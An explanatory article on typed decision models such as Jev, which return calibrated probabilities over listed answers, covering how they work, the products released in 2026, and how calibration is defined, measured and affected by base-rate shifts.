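# Calibrated probabilities from AI models that return typed answers instead of text

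## Models that return typed answers and probabilities instead of text

A typed decision model is an AI model that reads a text or structured record along with questions whose possible answers the user has listed. For each question, it returns a probability for every listed answer instead of writing text. Developers use these models for small judgments inside a larger program, such as which team should get a complaint, whether an email is a phishing attempt, or whether a coding agent's next command is safe to run. The first product sold under this description was Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft released their own versions within a month.

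TypeSafe and Microsoft both call the probabilities calibrated, which means roughly that about nine in ten answers given a probability of 0.9 are right. Much of the models' usefulness depends on this. If the claim holds, a developer can set a probability threshold based on how many mistakes they will tolerate, let the program act alone on answers above it, and send the rest to a person.

### One request, taken apart

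*What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from Jevals, a site that benchmarks the model, contains a real request from 21 September. The state, the material the model has to judge, is a support ticket. In it, a customer writes that a third payout this week has bounced with an error code, that two contractors need their money by Friday, and that the company's status page shows no problem. The request includes four questions about the ticket, which cover Jev's three question types.

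The answer to a Choice question is one option from a list. Here the question is which of four teams (billing, technical, account or sales) should handle the ticket, and each team has a short description. Jev assigned billing a probability of 0.97, which leaves 0.03 for the other three combined.

A Score question asks for a level on an ordered scale. This one asks how frustrated the customer is, from Calm (level 0) through Mildly annoyed (1) and Frustrated (2) to Angry (3). The most likely level was Frustrated, at 0.66. Jev also returns an expected level, the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities, and here it was 2.34. Jevals prints only those two figures for the ticket, but they settle the rest of the distribution. The average can reach 2.34 only if the remaining 0.34 sits entirely on Angry:

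2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34

The answer to a Noul question is the probability that a statement is true. According to *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026), TypeSafe's chief executive confirmed that the name is short for Bernoulli, as in the probability distribution for a single yes-or-no event. For the two Noul questions about the ticket, Jev gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needs a reply today and 0.07 that the customer is asking for a refund.

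All four answers came back in 0.45 seconds. Jevals then sketches code that could use them to put the ticket in the billing queue, sort tickets by mood, and reply first to any ticket whose probability of needing a reply today is above 0.9. This ticket's probability is 0.89, just below the threshold. Whether that is the right outcome depends on whether about 89 of every 100 tickets given a probability of 0.89 actually need a reply today, which the developer can't determine from the response.

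The field that Jev labels "confidence" is easy to misread. Jev computes it from the whole distribution, and it is not the probability that the answer is right. It also differs from the top probability, which is the probability of the most likely option. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces the example response from TypeSafe's quick-start page, about a customer who has failed for three days to connect a payment account. Jev answers the routing question with probabilities of 0.840 for technical, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales, while the confidence field is 0.596.

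An expected level can also hide the distribution of probabilities behind it. The same example scores the customer's frustration at 1.035 on a scale of three levels (calm, frustrated but polite, furious). That score could come from a model that was nearly sure of the middle level, or from one that put 0.4825 on calm, 0.5175 on furious and nothing on the middle level. According to the table of return values in TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Choice and Score both return the full set of probabilities with the main answer, so the caller can check which distribution produced it.

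Sometimes the probabilities of the other options matter too. In another request that Jevals recorded, the decision was whether a coding agent should force-push to a shared code repository, which can overwrite other people's work. The options were to run the command, ask a human first, or block it. Jev returned "ask" at 0.50 and "block" at 0.49. A program that reads only the top option would treat this answer the same as a ticket routed at 0.97, even though "block" was almost as probable as "ask".

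### What sets the interface apart

*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), an audit of the first 28 papers on the subject, defines these models by three properties.

The caller declares the options when making the request, and the distribution covers only those options. In Jev, a Choice can have up to 255 options, and a Score can have two to ten levels.

The model can take many questions about the same state in one pass, and it evaluates each without seeing the answers to the others. Extra questions therefore add little time. In one study that Tang and Zheng cite, asking Jev for 17 labels at once instead of one raised the median response time only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds, though network overhead may partly explain why the increase was so small. The interface doesn't ensure that the answers agree with each other, and any combining happens in the developer's code.

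The last property is that these models return the probability distribution itself. Older systems often computed probabilities to choose a label, then discarded them. The designers of these newer models expect downstream code to use the probabilities for setting thresholds, ranking, or deciding when to hand a case to someone else.

A conventional trained classifier also returns a score for each label, and is usually faster. But its developer fixes the labels at training time and needs labelled examples for each. Adding a fifth support team means collecting data and training again, whereas with Jev the developer adds a line to the request.

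Another alternative is to restrict a language model's output to a schema, which is often called constrained decoding. Software blocks every token that would break the required format, so the model can write only an allowed answer. But the model still generates text token by token, and it returns an answer without a probability distribution unless the developer asks it to write a probability as well.

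Critics objected early on that Jev is only a zero-shot classifier, a long-standing name for a model that sorts text into categories supplied when it is used. Jevals largely concedes this, but answers that the practical difference from a trained classifier is that users can describe options in words and change them with any request. This distinguishes Jev from trained classifiers but not from other zero-shot ones, which have allowed the same thing for years. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach back to work from 2019 and describes the new models as extending it to several typed questions per input. Tang and Zheng similarly find a precursor for every component, and conclude that what users can observe is mostly a packaging of known parts: caller-defined options, guaranteed valid output, shared processing across questions, and a probability meant for direct use.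 The package is no less useful for this, but decades of earlier findings about classifier probabilities probably apply to it.

People often call these models "non-generative", meaning only that they don't write text. The word can mislead readers with a background in statistics, where a generative classifier, such as naive Bayes, models how the inputs in each class arise, p(x | y), and how common each class is, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the class. A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression, models p(y | x) directly. The network underneath a "non-generative" model may still be able to write text. Several of the open models are language models from which the software reads only the probabilities of the permitted answer labels, and OpenAI's service runs on GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI also sells for writing text. Whether Jev's network can write text is unknown, because TypeSafe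 has not published its architecture. TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM", while Willison calls it a new shape of LLM in his headline.

### From Jev to the present offerings

Diogo Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, previously worked at OpenAI on the methods that led to ChatGPT. In the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), he presents Jev as the result of two years of unannounced work and as the first "System One model". The term borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who used System 1 for fast, intuitive judgment and System 2 for slow deliberation. The post is dated 14 September 2026, while Tang and Zheng date the start of early access to 15 September. Almeida attributes the calibrated probabilities to a new training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, whose details TypeSafe has not disclosed.

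Tang and Zheng's 28 papers all appeared between 19 and 24 September, and name at least fifteen open systems with a similar interface. The systems vary a good deal. JevLite adapts a language model with four billion parameters, Laya uses a smaller text encoder that was not built to generate text, and SemIf-4B is an existing language model with no extra training. A later family, Decision 2.0 from the vLLM Semantic Router Team, includes a model with 27 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues found about as accurate as Jev.

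OpenAI announced its Decisions API at its developer conference at the end of September. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), a note on the 6 October release, Willison calls the API "Jev-style" and says it has the same three question types as Jev, with "predicate" in place of Noul. The API became generally available on 22 October, according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). By then a single request could hold 400 questions, double the earlier limit, according to the news report *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

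Microsoft introduced its first model on 9 October. The announcement, *Microsoft-Decision-1* (2026), describes further training of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, to score a fixed set of options in a single pass. Version 1.1, which Microsoft (2026) made generally available on 18 November, builds on Google's Gemma 4 instead. Microsoft's *Announcing Decision APIs as actions in Azure Logic Apps* (2026) describes the Yes/No, Choice and Score steps that the company put into a public preview of its workflow software on 17 November. These steps let people add such judgments to a workflow without deploying a model themselves.

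TypeSafe has moved from version 1.13.0, which nearly all the early studies tested, to 1.14.0. The release post, TypeSafe AI's *Jev*, claims small improvements in all areas, with the largest in languages other than English. The new version also offers experimental support for image input, longer documents, and a new answer type that returns a box around part of an image, but the company doesn't yet guarantee these features for production use.

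| | Built on | Accepts | Price per million input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | Not public | Text and structured data; images experimentally | $0.042 at launch |
| OpenAI Decisions API | GPT-6 Luna | Text, images and structured data | $0.10 at release in October |
| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | Gemma 4 26B A4 | Text and images | $0.042 (standard global service) |

None of the three charges for output, since there is hardly any.

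### Whether such a model can hallucinate

Almeida's launch post states that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". This claim rests on a guarantee about types. Jev distributes its probability over the options in the request, so it can't return an answer that isn't among them. If a request lists four support teams, for example, Jev can't return a fifth. Almeida invites readers to test this and points out that a single counter-example would refute it.

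But the guarantee covers only the form of the answer, and most people who complain of hallucination mean that a model gave them a false answer and presented it as certain. If Jev had sent the payout ticket to sales with probability 0.97, the answer would have been confident and wrong but still correctly typed. A program that ignored the ticket and always returned the first option with probability 1 would also satisfy the guarantee.

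The launch post can be used to defend the claim, because it lists hallucinations among the things a generated string can turn out to be, along with code, chat responses and refusals. In that sense, a hallucination is a piece of free text, such as an invented citation, so a model that produces no free text cannot hallucinate. This usage is consistent, and the guarantee is useful to a developer whose program used to crash on made-up categories. Almeida also argues that Jev reports its uncertainty, which matters because a model that does a task correctly 95% of the time cannot automate it unless it can also signal when it is in the other 5%. That argument is better, but making it means giving up the literal claim, because it matters only for a model that is sometimes wrong.

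Jev's most likely option was correct in 72.6% of cases, averaged over the 87 tasks on which Chen and colleagues tested models without an interactive environment. Even a perfectly calibrated model would still get three in a hundred wrong among the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.97.

The closed list of options even adds a kind of error that free text doesn't have. Because the probabilities in a Choice must sum to 1, a model given a ticket that belongs to none of the four teams still has to divide all its probability among them, and every answer it can give is false. Jevals therefore advises adding an "other" option, but the developer has to think of including it.

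A model's risk of confident error depends a good deal on where the answer comes from. A grounded question is one the model can answer by reading the supplied state or inferring from it. "Is the customer asking for a refund?" is grounded if the state includes the customer's ticket. A closed-book question is one the model must answer from what it learned in training, such as "In which year did the Suez Canal open?", with the options 1859, 1869 and 1879 and nothing relevant in the state. The canal opened in 1869, but digging began in 1859, which makes 1859 a tempting wrong answer. Jev returns the same fields for both kinds of question, and they don't show whether a probability is based on the state or on what the model learned in training.

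TypeSafe recommends its model for judgments that a very knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds "given the right context", which mostly describes grounded questions. Some ordinary questions seem grounded but depend on information missing from the context. For example, whether the customer with the bounced payout needs a reply today depends on the current date, because the customer's deadline is Friday. The state that Jevals shows contains a sender, a subject line and a message but no date, and Jev still returned 0.89.

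## What it means for the probabilities to be calibrated

Statisticians call probabilities calibrated if they match frequencies, as the payout ticket's 0.89 is meant to. The idea is much older than AI models. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, uses weather forecasters as the standard case. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Dawid notes that experienced forecasters mostly meet this standard.

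For a yes-or-no question, let Y be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let p̂ be the probability of yes that the model returns. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it returns,

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

A model's probabilities are calibrated if the true answer is yes for 70% of the questions for which it returned 0.7, and the share of yes answers also matches every other probability it returned, such as 0.2 or 0.95.

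The check is simple to run on Jev. Tang and Zheng report that its probabilities run from 0.01 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, so the answers fall into at most 100 groups, and a tester can count the share of yeses in each. But the result always describes a group of answers. Whether or not the payout ticket needs a reply today, that outcome alone wouldn't show that 0.89 was the wrong probability.

### Several options

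A Choice returns several probabilities at once, and there are weaker and stronger ways to require that they match frequencies.

The weakest version concerns only the top probability. Among answers whose top probability is 0.6, the top option should be right 60% of the time. Researchers call this confidence calibration, but it is unrelated to Jev's confidence field. A stricter version, classwise or marginal calibration, treats each option as a separate yes-or-no question. Among all tickets for which sales received 0.05, 5% should belong to sales, whichever team has the highest probability. The strictest version, canonical calibration, requires that among tickets with the same complete distribution, the right answers are spread across the teams in those proportions.

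Suppose a model returns one and the same distribution for each of 100 tickets:

| Team | Probability returned | Tickets that belong there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | 0.60 | 60 |
| Technical | 0.25 | 5 |
| Account | 0.10 | 10 |
| Sales | 0.05 | 25 |

The top option, billing, is right for 60 tickets out of 100, so the model passes the weakest test perfectly. It fails the strictest test because its probability for technical is five times too high and its probability for sales is five times too low. This error would never show up in a program that reads only the top option, but it would quickly show up in one that forwards a ticket to the second most likely team whenever billing sends it back. According to the distribution, technical should be right for 25 of the 40 returned tickets, but it is right for only 5.

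Passing the option-by-option test doesn't guarantee that the full distribution is calibrated either, or even that the top probability is. The test pools tickets with different distributions, so an error in one can cancel an error in another. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, constructs a classifier that is calibrated for each option separately but not for the top one. The option-by-option test groups every case where option 1 received 0.4, including a case with the distribution (0.4, 0.6, 0.0). The top-option test uses only those cases where 0.4 was the highest number, such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and their outcomes may differ from those of the rest.

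*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) points out another gap in the weakest version of calibration, which ignores which option came top. For example, a model's 0.6 answers might be right 80% of the time when the top team is billing and 40% of the time when it is sales. With equal numbers of each, the answers are right 60% of the time overall, so the model passes even though 0.6 is wrong for both teams. The paper proposes grouping answers by the top option as well as its probability, which seems the better test for a developer who sets a separate threshold for each team.

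Testers rarely check the strictest version of calibration because doing so takes too much data. The more options there are, the more distributions a model can return, and each needs its own group of examples. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to tell a perfectly calibrated model from a badly calibrated one, in this strict sense, grows exponentially with the number of options. *Top-label calibration* treats even four or five options as out of reach, and Jev accepts 255. So for a Choice with many options, any calibration claim that someone has checked concerns the top probability or individual options.

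The confidence field doesn't belong in any of these tests. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies with the model, gives the formula that TypeSafe documented by early October for a Choice with n options:

confidence = (top probability − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

This rescales the top probability so that an even spread over the options gives 0 and certainty gives 1. For the distribution in the table it gives (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.47, although the top option is right 60% of the time. A tester who mistook the field for a probability would report that the model was underconfident when it wasn't. (TypeSafe's quick-start example, with 0.840 on the top of three options and a confidence of 0.596, doesn't fit this formula, which gives 0.76. A measure based on the entropy of the distribution gives about 0.59, so the company may have changed its definition.)

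### Ordered levels

All three versions apply to a Score as well, with levels in place of options. The order of the levels allows two more.

For ordered levels, one option is to ask about a level or anything above it. "At least Frustrated" is a yes-or-no event whose probability is the sum of the probabilities for Frustrated and Angry, so the definition of calibration for yes-or-no answers applies. This suits a program that acts at or above a certain level.

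The other concerns the expected level S, which is the single number most programs will read. It is calibrated if, among all tickets with the same S, the average true level equals S. For the payout ticket S was 2.34, from 0.66 on Frustrated (level 2) and 0.34 on Angry (level 3). Suppose that among tickets with this distribution, raters find 20% Mildly annoyed, 26% Frustrated and 54% Angry. The average is still right:

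1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.26 + 3 × 0.54 = 2.34

But 54% of customers are angry, where the model gave 34%. This matters little to a team that sorts its tickets by S, but a team that staffs its complaints desk by the probability of Angry will have too few people.

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) puts the same statements to Jev as a Noul, as a Choice between True and False, and as a Score with ten levels from Completely False to Completely True. It treats the Score's expected level as the probability that the statement is true. The Noul and the Score were well calibrated, and the Choice was less so. But a level halfway up the scale most naturally means "half true", whereas a probability of 0.5 means that the statement is as likely to be wholly true as wholly false, so the expected level can match the probability numerically without being the same judgment.

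### Calibration without discrimination

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Dawid uses this case to show that calibration is not sufficient for good forecasts.

The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases where the answer is yes. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen yes case receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen no case, with ties counting half. The constant forecaster scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Because AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked, a model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a calibrated model leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes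 the probabilities too low.

Poor calibration is the less serious failure if the model ranks well, because a developer with some labelled examples can fit a correction from stated probabilities to observed frequencies. No such correction helps the constant forecaster, since any formula applied to 0.3 every day gives the same number every day.

The Brier score takes account of both properties. For N yes-or-no questions it is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

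Brier = (1/N) Σ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. To see what goes into it, group the questions by the probability returned. Let group k contain nₖ questions with probability pₖ, let oₖ be the share of them where the answer is yes, and let o be the share over all N questions. Then

Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

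The first term is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how far the groups differ from the overall share, and it lowers the score. The last is the uncertainty in the questions themselves, which no model can change. Three imaginary spam filters, tested on mail of which half is spam, show how the terms trade off:

| Filter | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
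| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always returns 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Returns 0.7 for half the mail (70% spam) and 0.3 for the rest (30% spam) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Returns 0.99 for half the mail (90% spam) and 0.01 for the rest (10% spam) | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0981 |

The last filter is overconfident but still has by far the best score, because it separates spam from other mail much better. Correcting its probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 would improve its score to 0.09. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Jev, which judged whether documents were relevant to search queries. Only 66% of the query-document pairs to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9 were relevant, but after recalibration Jev had a lower Brier score than four older relevance models, mainly because it separated relevant from irrelevant documents better.

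The uncertainty term makes Brier scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. Where a tenth of the mail is spam, a filter that always returns 0.1 scores 0.09, the same as the corrected filter's score on the harder mix. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that however good a model is, its expected Brier score can't fall below p(1 − p), where p is the true chance given the information available to the model. When p is 0.7, this minimum is 0.21.

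### Expected calibration error and its bins

Published tests more often report the expected calibration error, or ECE, which leaves discrimination out. The tester sorts answers into M bins by probability, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (size of bin / N) × | share right in bin − average probability in bin |

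An ECE of 0.05 means that the probabilities are off by five percentage points on average. The measure is probably popular because it is so easy to understand. But the constant forecaster gets a perfect ECE, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins and is statistically biased.

Wide bins lower the measured calibration error. Suppose half the answers in a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 have a probability of 0.62 and are right 72% of the time, while the other half have a probability of 0.78 and are right 68% of the time. Every probability in the bin is off by 0.10, but the average probability and the share of right answers are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the measured error.

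Small samples inflate the expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a probability of 0.7, chance alone will often make six, eight or nine of them right instead of seven. ECE takes absolute values, so a surplus in one bin doesn't offset a shortfall in another. The average gap between the stated probability and the fraction correct is about 0.11 for ten such answers and about 0.012 for a thousand. A tester who spreads 200 answers over 20 bins will therefore find a sizeable error even in a perfectly calibrated model. Wider bins reduce this effect, but they let overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. An ECE means little without the number of answers and the bins used, and small differences between two models may be noise.

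Pooling datasets also cancels some errors, because overconfidence on one dataset offsets underconfidence on another. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 for Jev's Choice answers when it pools 22 datasets, and an average ECE of 0.074 when it computes the error separately for each of 33 datasets with Choice or Noul questions. The two sets of questions differ, but pooling probably accounts for part of the gap. A developer has only one such dataset, so the per-dataset average is more relevant.

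### Calibrated for which questions

The probability in the definition, P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p), is taken over a population of questions, so the same model can be calibrated for one company's mail and miscalibrated for another's.

In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Alex Molas (2026) uses this fact to argue against TypeSafe's claim. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mixes of mail. Jev returns the same probability for the same email and question, whichever company sends it. If emails given that probability are spam more often at one company than at the other, the probability can't match the frequency at both. Molas concludes that training can make Jev calibrated on TypeSafe's own data, but not on data it never sees.

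An example shows how large the effect can be. At company A half the mail is spam, and Jev's 0.7 is exactly right there. At company B only a tenth is spam. Assume that spam looks the same at both companies and so does other mail, so that a given kind of email receives 0.7 equally often in both places. For every 1,000 emails:

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 500 | 100 |
| Other mail | 500 | 900 |
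| Spam that receives 0.7 | 70 | 14 |
| Other mail that receives 0.7 | 30 | 54 |
| Share of spam among the 0.7s | 70 of 100 = 0.70 | 14 of 68 = 0.21 |

At both companies, the model assigns a spam probability of 0.7 to 14% of spam and 6% of other mail. Company B has much more other mail, so that 6% amounts to more emails. If Company B deletes everything at 0.7, nearly eight in ten of the deleted emails will be good, rather than the three in ten it expects.

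Bayes' rule gives the same result for any pair of base rates. Write probabilities as odds, p/(1 − p), and multiply the stated odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

7/3 × (1/9) / (1/1) = 7/27, which is a probability of 7/34, or 0.21

High probabilities suffer too. A 0.97 that is right at company A should read 0.78 at company B.

How far this supports Molas's title depends on the source of the model's uncertainty. If a model returned, for every text, the exact share of questions with that text whose answer is yes, and that share were the same everywhere, the model would stay calibrated however the mix of texts changed. Grounded questions come closest to meeting these conditions. For example, whether a customer is asking for a refund depends on the ticket's text, not on how many other customers want refunds. The text of an email, however, often isn't enough to tell whether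 it is spam. An invoice from an unknown supplier may be routine at a company with hundreds of suppliers and fraudulent at one with three.

Even with grounded questions, a real model's probabilities are at best right on average within each group. Suppose the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right 90% of the time for short tickets and 50% for long ones, and the two kinds of ticket are equally common. The model is calibrated over that mix, but a company that receives only long tickets will find those answers right 50% of the time. A calibration result from other data therefore can't establish that Jev is calibrated on a given company's data, though it may be.

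Statisticians had reached a stronger version decades earlier, in answer to a question that Dawid left open. For any rule for making forecasts in sequence, Oakes (1985) constructs a world where the forecasts never match the true probabilities. For example, when the rule gives rain a probability of 0.3, the true probability is 0.8, and when the rule gives 0.7, the true probability is 0.3. The construction is artificial, but it shows that no method, for Jev or anything else, can be calibrated in every possible world.

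A good reply to Molas is that the two companies can send different inputs. Company B can add a sentence to the state saying that one in ten of its emails is spam, and a model that reasoned correctly from that sentence could return 0.21 for an email that gets 0.7 at company A.

*General Decision Models* (2026) tests a simple version of the required skill. Each of 100 items gives the number of cases with each of four labels, A to D, and asks for the label of a hidden case, with no other information. The right probabilities are therefore the proportions. Jev picked the most common label on all 100 items but gave it an average probability of 89.35%, when its average share was 35.60%. On another 100 items, which added an observation that should shift the proportions, Jev picked the most likely label 67 times. Molas cites a cruder case, posted on X, in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability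 of landing heads.

Text models have made the same mistake. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* reports that gpt-4o put 99.7% of its probability on red when the prompt described a blind draw from 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The models may be treating the question as a request for the best guess. Label A is the best guess if it has the largest share, so 0.89 could be a fair estimate that "A" is the answer to give, even though it is a terrible estimate that the hidden case is an A. These items are very different from spam filtering, and a closer test would add the base rate to real emails and check whether the 0.7s fell to about 0.21. Still, a model that can't turn proportions into probabilities when that is the whole task is unlikely to weigh them correctly against the text of an email.

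A related problem arises when the developer leaves out information about the population that people take for granted. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* asked about 28 emotions with a separate Noul for each, and Jev answered yes too often. Jev answers each question separately, and nothing in its input indicates that usually only one or two of the 28 apply.

The developer can make the correction outside the model instead. The formula above requires the base rate at which Jev's probabilities would be right, which nobody outside TypeSafe knows, so the developer has to collect labeled examples. Molas suggests using a few hundred from the company's own data and applying Platt scaling, which fits a line to the log-odds of the probabilities. A change of base rate moves all the log-odds by the same amount (by −2.2 in the spam example), so the fitted line can correct for it, along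 with some general over- or underconfidence. The resulting probabilities are calibrated for that company's mail as long as the mail stays the same.

### What 0.7 says about a single email

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what a单 probability of 0.7 from a properly recalibrated model means for one particular email.

On the frequency reading, a probability is a share of some class of cases, so 0.7 describes the class. That is enough for many purposes. A company that deletes 1,000 such emails can expect to lose about 300 good ones and can estimate the cost. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues that calibration helps in estimating average losses but does not make a model useful for deciding individual cases. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further and calls long-run frequency irrelevant to judging the probability of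 any particular event.

The other reading treats a probability as a degree of belief, which does apply to single cases. In the version Dawid uses, which comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, your probability that the email is spam is 0.7 if you think 70 cents is a fair price to buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if it is spam. Your beliefs must be coherent, meaning that no set of bets at your prices is certain to lose you money.

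Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster who makes a forecast each day, and learns the outcome before making the next, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This also holds for any selection of days, provided the choice of each day doesn't use that day's outcome. A coherent forecaster therefore can't admit the possibility of being miscalibrated in the long run, but real forecasters often are miscalibrated and know it. Dawid took this as a reason to doubt that coherence is always the right standard.

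This doesn't show that Jev's probabilities are calibrated. A coherent forecaster's certainty that it is calibrated may be badly mistaken. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane notes that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. The theorem also requires feedback, and Jev doesn't learn whether its last answer was right. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) concludes that without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if it regards them as independent. One model's answers to one question are unlikely to be independent, since a single misunderstanding of what the company means by "spam" would make many of them wrong.

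Dawid sees no dilemma when the forecaster is a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis tuned on past patients. People use such a system tentatively and change or drop it when its predictions conflict with the outcomes. It seems right to treat a typed decision model the same way. If a developer acts on the model's 0.7 as a degree of belief, that belief is the developer's, and it is only as reliable as the model's record of past predictions.

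We still have to choose which emails to count. Suppose 70% of all emails that receive a 0.7 probability of being spam are spam, but among those emails, the figure is 20% for known senders and 90% for emails with an attachment. If an email comes from a known sender and has an attachment, all three frequencies are correct, but they can't all be its probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the class seems sensible, but it eventually leaves too few emails to count, and the narrowest class contains only the email in question.

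Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rivals to the frequency reading, including the degree-of-belief reading, face their own versions of the reference class problem, though many regard it as fatal to the frequency reading in particular. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the same point about medicine. A doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should determine it. Calibration doesn't settle which facts to use, because a model's probabilities can be calibrated over all emails but wrong both for emails from known senders and for emails with attachments.

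In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that the problem is easier to handle when predicting for many individuals at once than when finding one individual's probability. Suppose one model gives each of a few thousand emails a 0.7 probability of being spam, and another, which also looks at the sender, gives the same emails 0.2. The models can't both be right on average about those emails. Counting the spam among them will show which model is further off, but it can't settle which number was better for any single email.

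## How a typed decision model produces its probabilities

In the models whose code is public, a neural network turns the text into lists of numbers, a small function uses these to give each option a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Whether options given a probability of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time depends on how the developers trained the network.

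### From a ticket to three probabilities

For example, a model might be given a ticket that reads "My payouts have failed three times" and asked which team should handle it, with the options payments, account and other. The model splits the ticket into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with information from other tokens.

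The question and its options go through the same network. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) describes how the open model Laya does this. Its software builds one sequence from the question, the options and the state, and puts a marker token in front of each option. Every token can draw on every other, so the vector at the marker for "payments" depends on that option's description, the question and the ticket. The same small network then turns each marker's vector into a score, so a caller can list new options without retraining.

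If the scores for k options are z₁ to zₖ, softmax gives option j the probability

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(zₖ / T)]

T is the temperature, a constant that developers can adjust after training. With T = 1 and some invented scores, the ticket comes out like this:

| Option | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments | 3.0 | 20.09 | 20.09 / 22.11 = 0.91 |
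| Account | 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 / 22.11 = 0.06 |
| Other | −0.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 / 22.11 = 0.03 |

A Noul works the same way with two options, yes and no, and a Score treats its levels as options before averaging them.

Softmax turns any scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, so the result is always a valid distribution, but its calibration depends entirely on the scores. With T = 2, the same three scores give 0.69, 0.18 and 0.13, which keeps the order of the options but implies a very different frequency with which payments is right.

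Many open models get their scores from a language model's existing vocabulary. The prompt lists the options as A, B and C and asks for a letter. The software reads the scores the language model gives those letters as its next token and applies softmax to them alone. Other models compare a vector for the question with a vector for each option. The choice of scoring method seems to matter little for accuracy. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Rastogi and Saravia (2026) trained five methods on the same small language model with the same data, and all five got between 81.3% and 82.0% of answers right on the kinds of data they had trained on. Moving from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 4 billion raised accuracy by 4 points on those kinds of data and by 11 points on unfamiliar datasets.

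In many designs, listing the options in a different order changes their scores. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that removes this effect. The network blocks attention between options and gives them all the same position in the sequence, so reordering them changes nothing beyond rounding. A later step compares the options with each other, without any information about their order.

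### What is known about Jev's internals

TypeSafe has published much less. Its launch post mentions a new architecture, a new training method and a "parallel sampler" that produces all outputs in a single query. Its documentation adds that Jev evaluates each question in isolation against the same state. For questions with many options, Tang and Zheng report that, according to the company, Jev first scores the options independently and then explicitly chooses among them. TypeSafe has given no formula for the scores or the probabilities, so it is only an assumption that Jev uses a softmax.

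Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, tried to infer the rest of Jev's architecture from 10,000 calls to the service, examining how response times grew with input length and what happened when the questions were reordered. Hume concludes that Jev is probably a causal transformer, the design behind most text-writing models, in which each token can use only the tokens before it. On this account, Jev encodes the state once, handles each question in a separate branch that has access to the state but not to the other questions, and reads the probabilities directly from the branch's final vectors. Given fifty questions about a long incident report, it would process the report once instead of fifty times.

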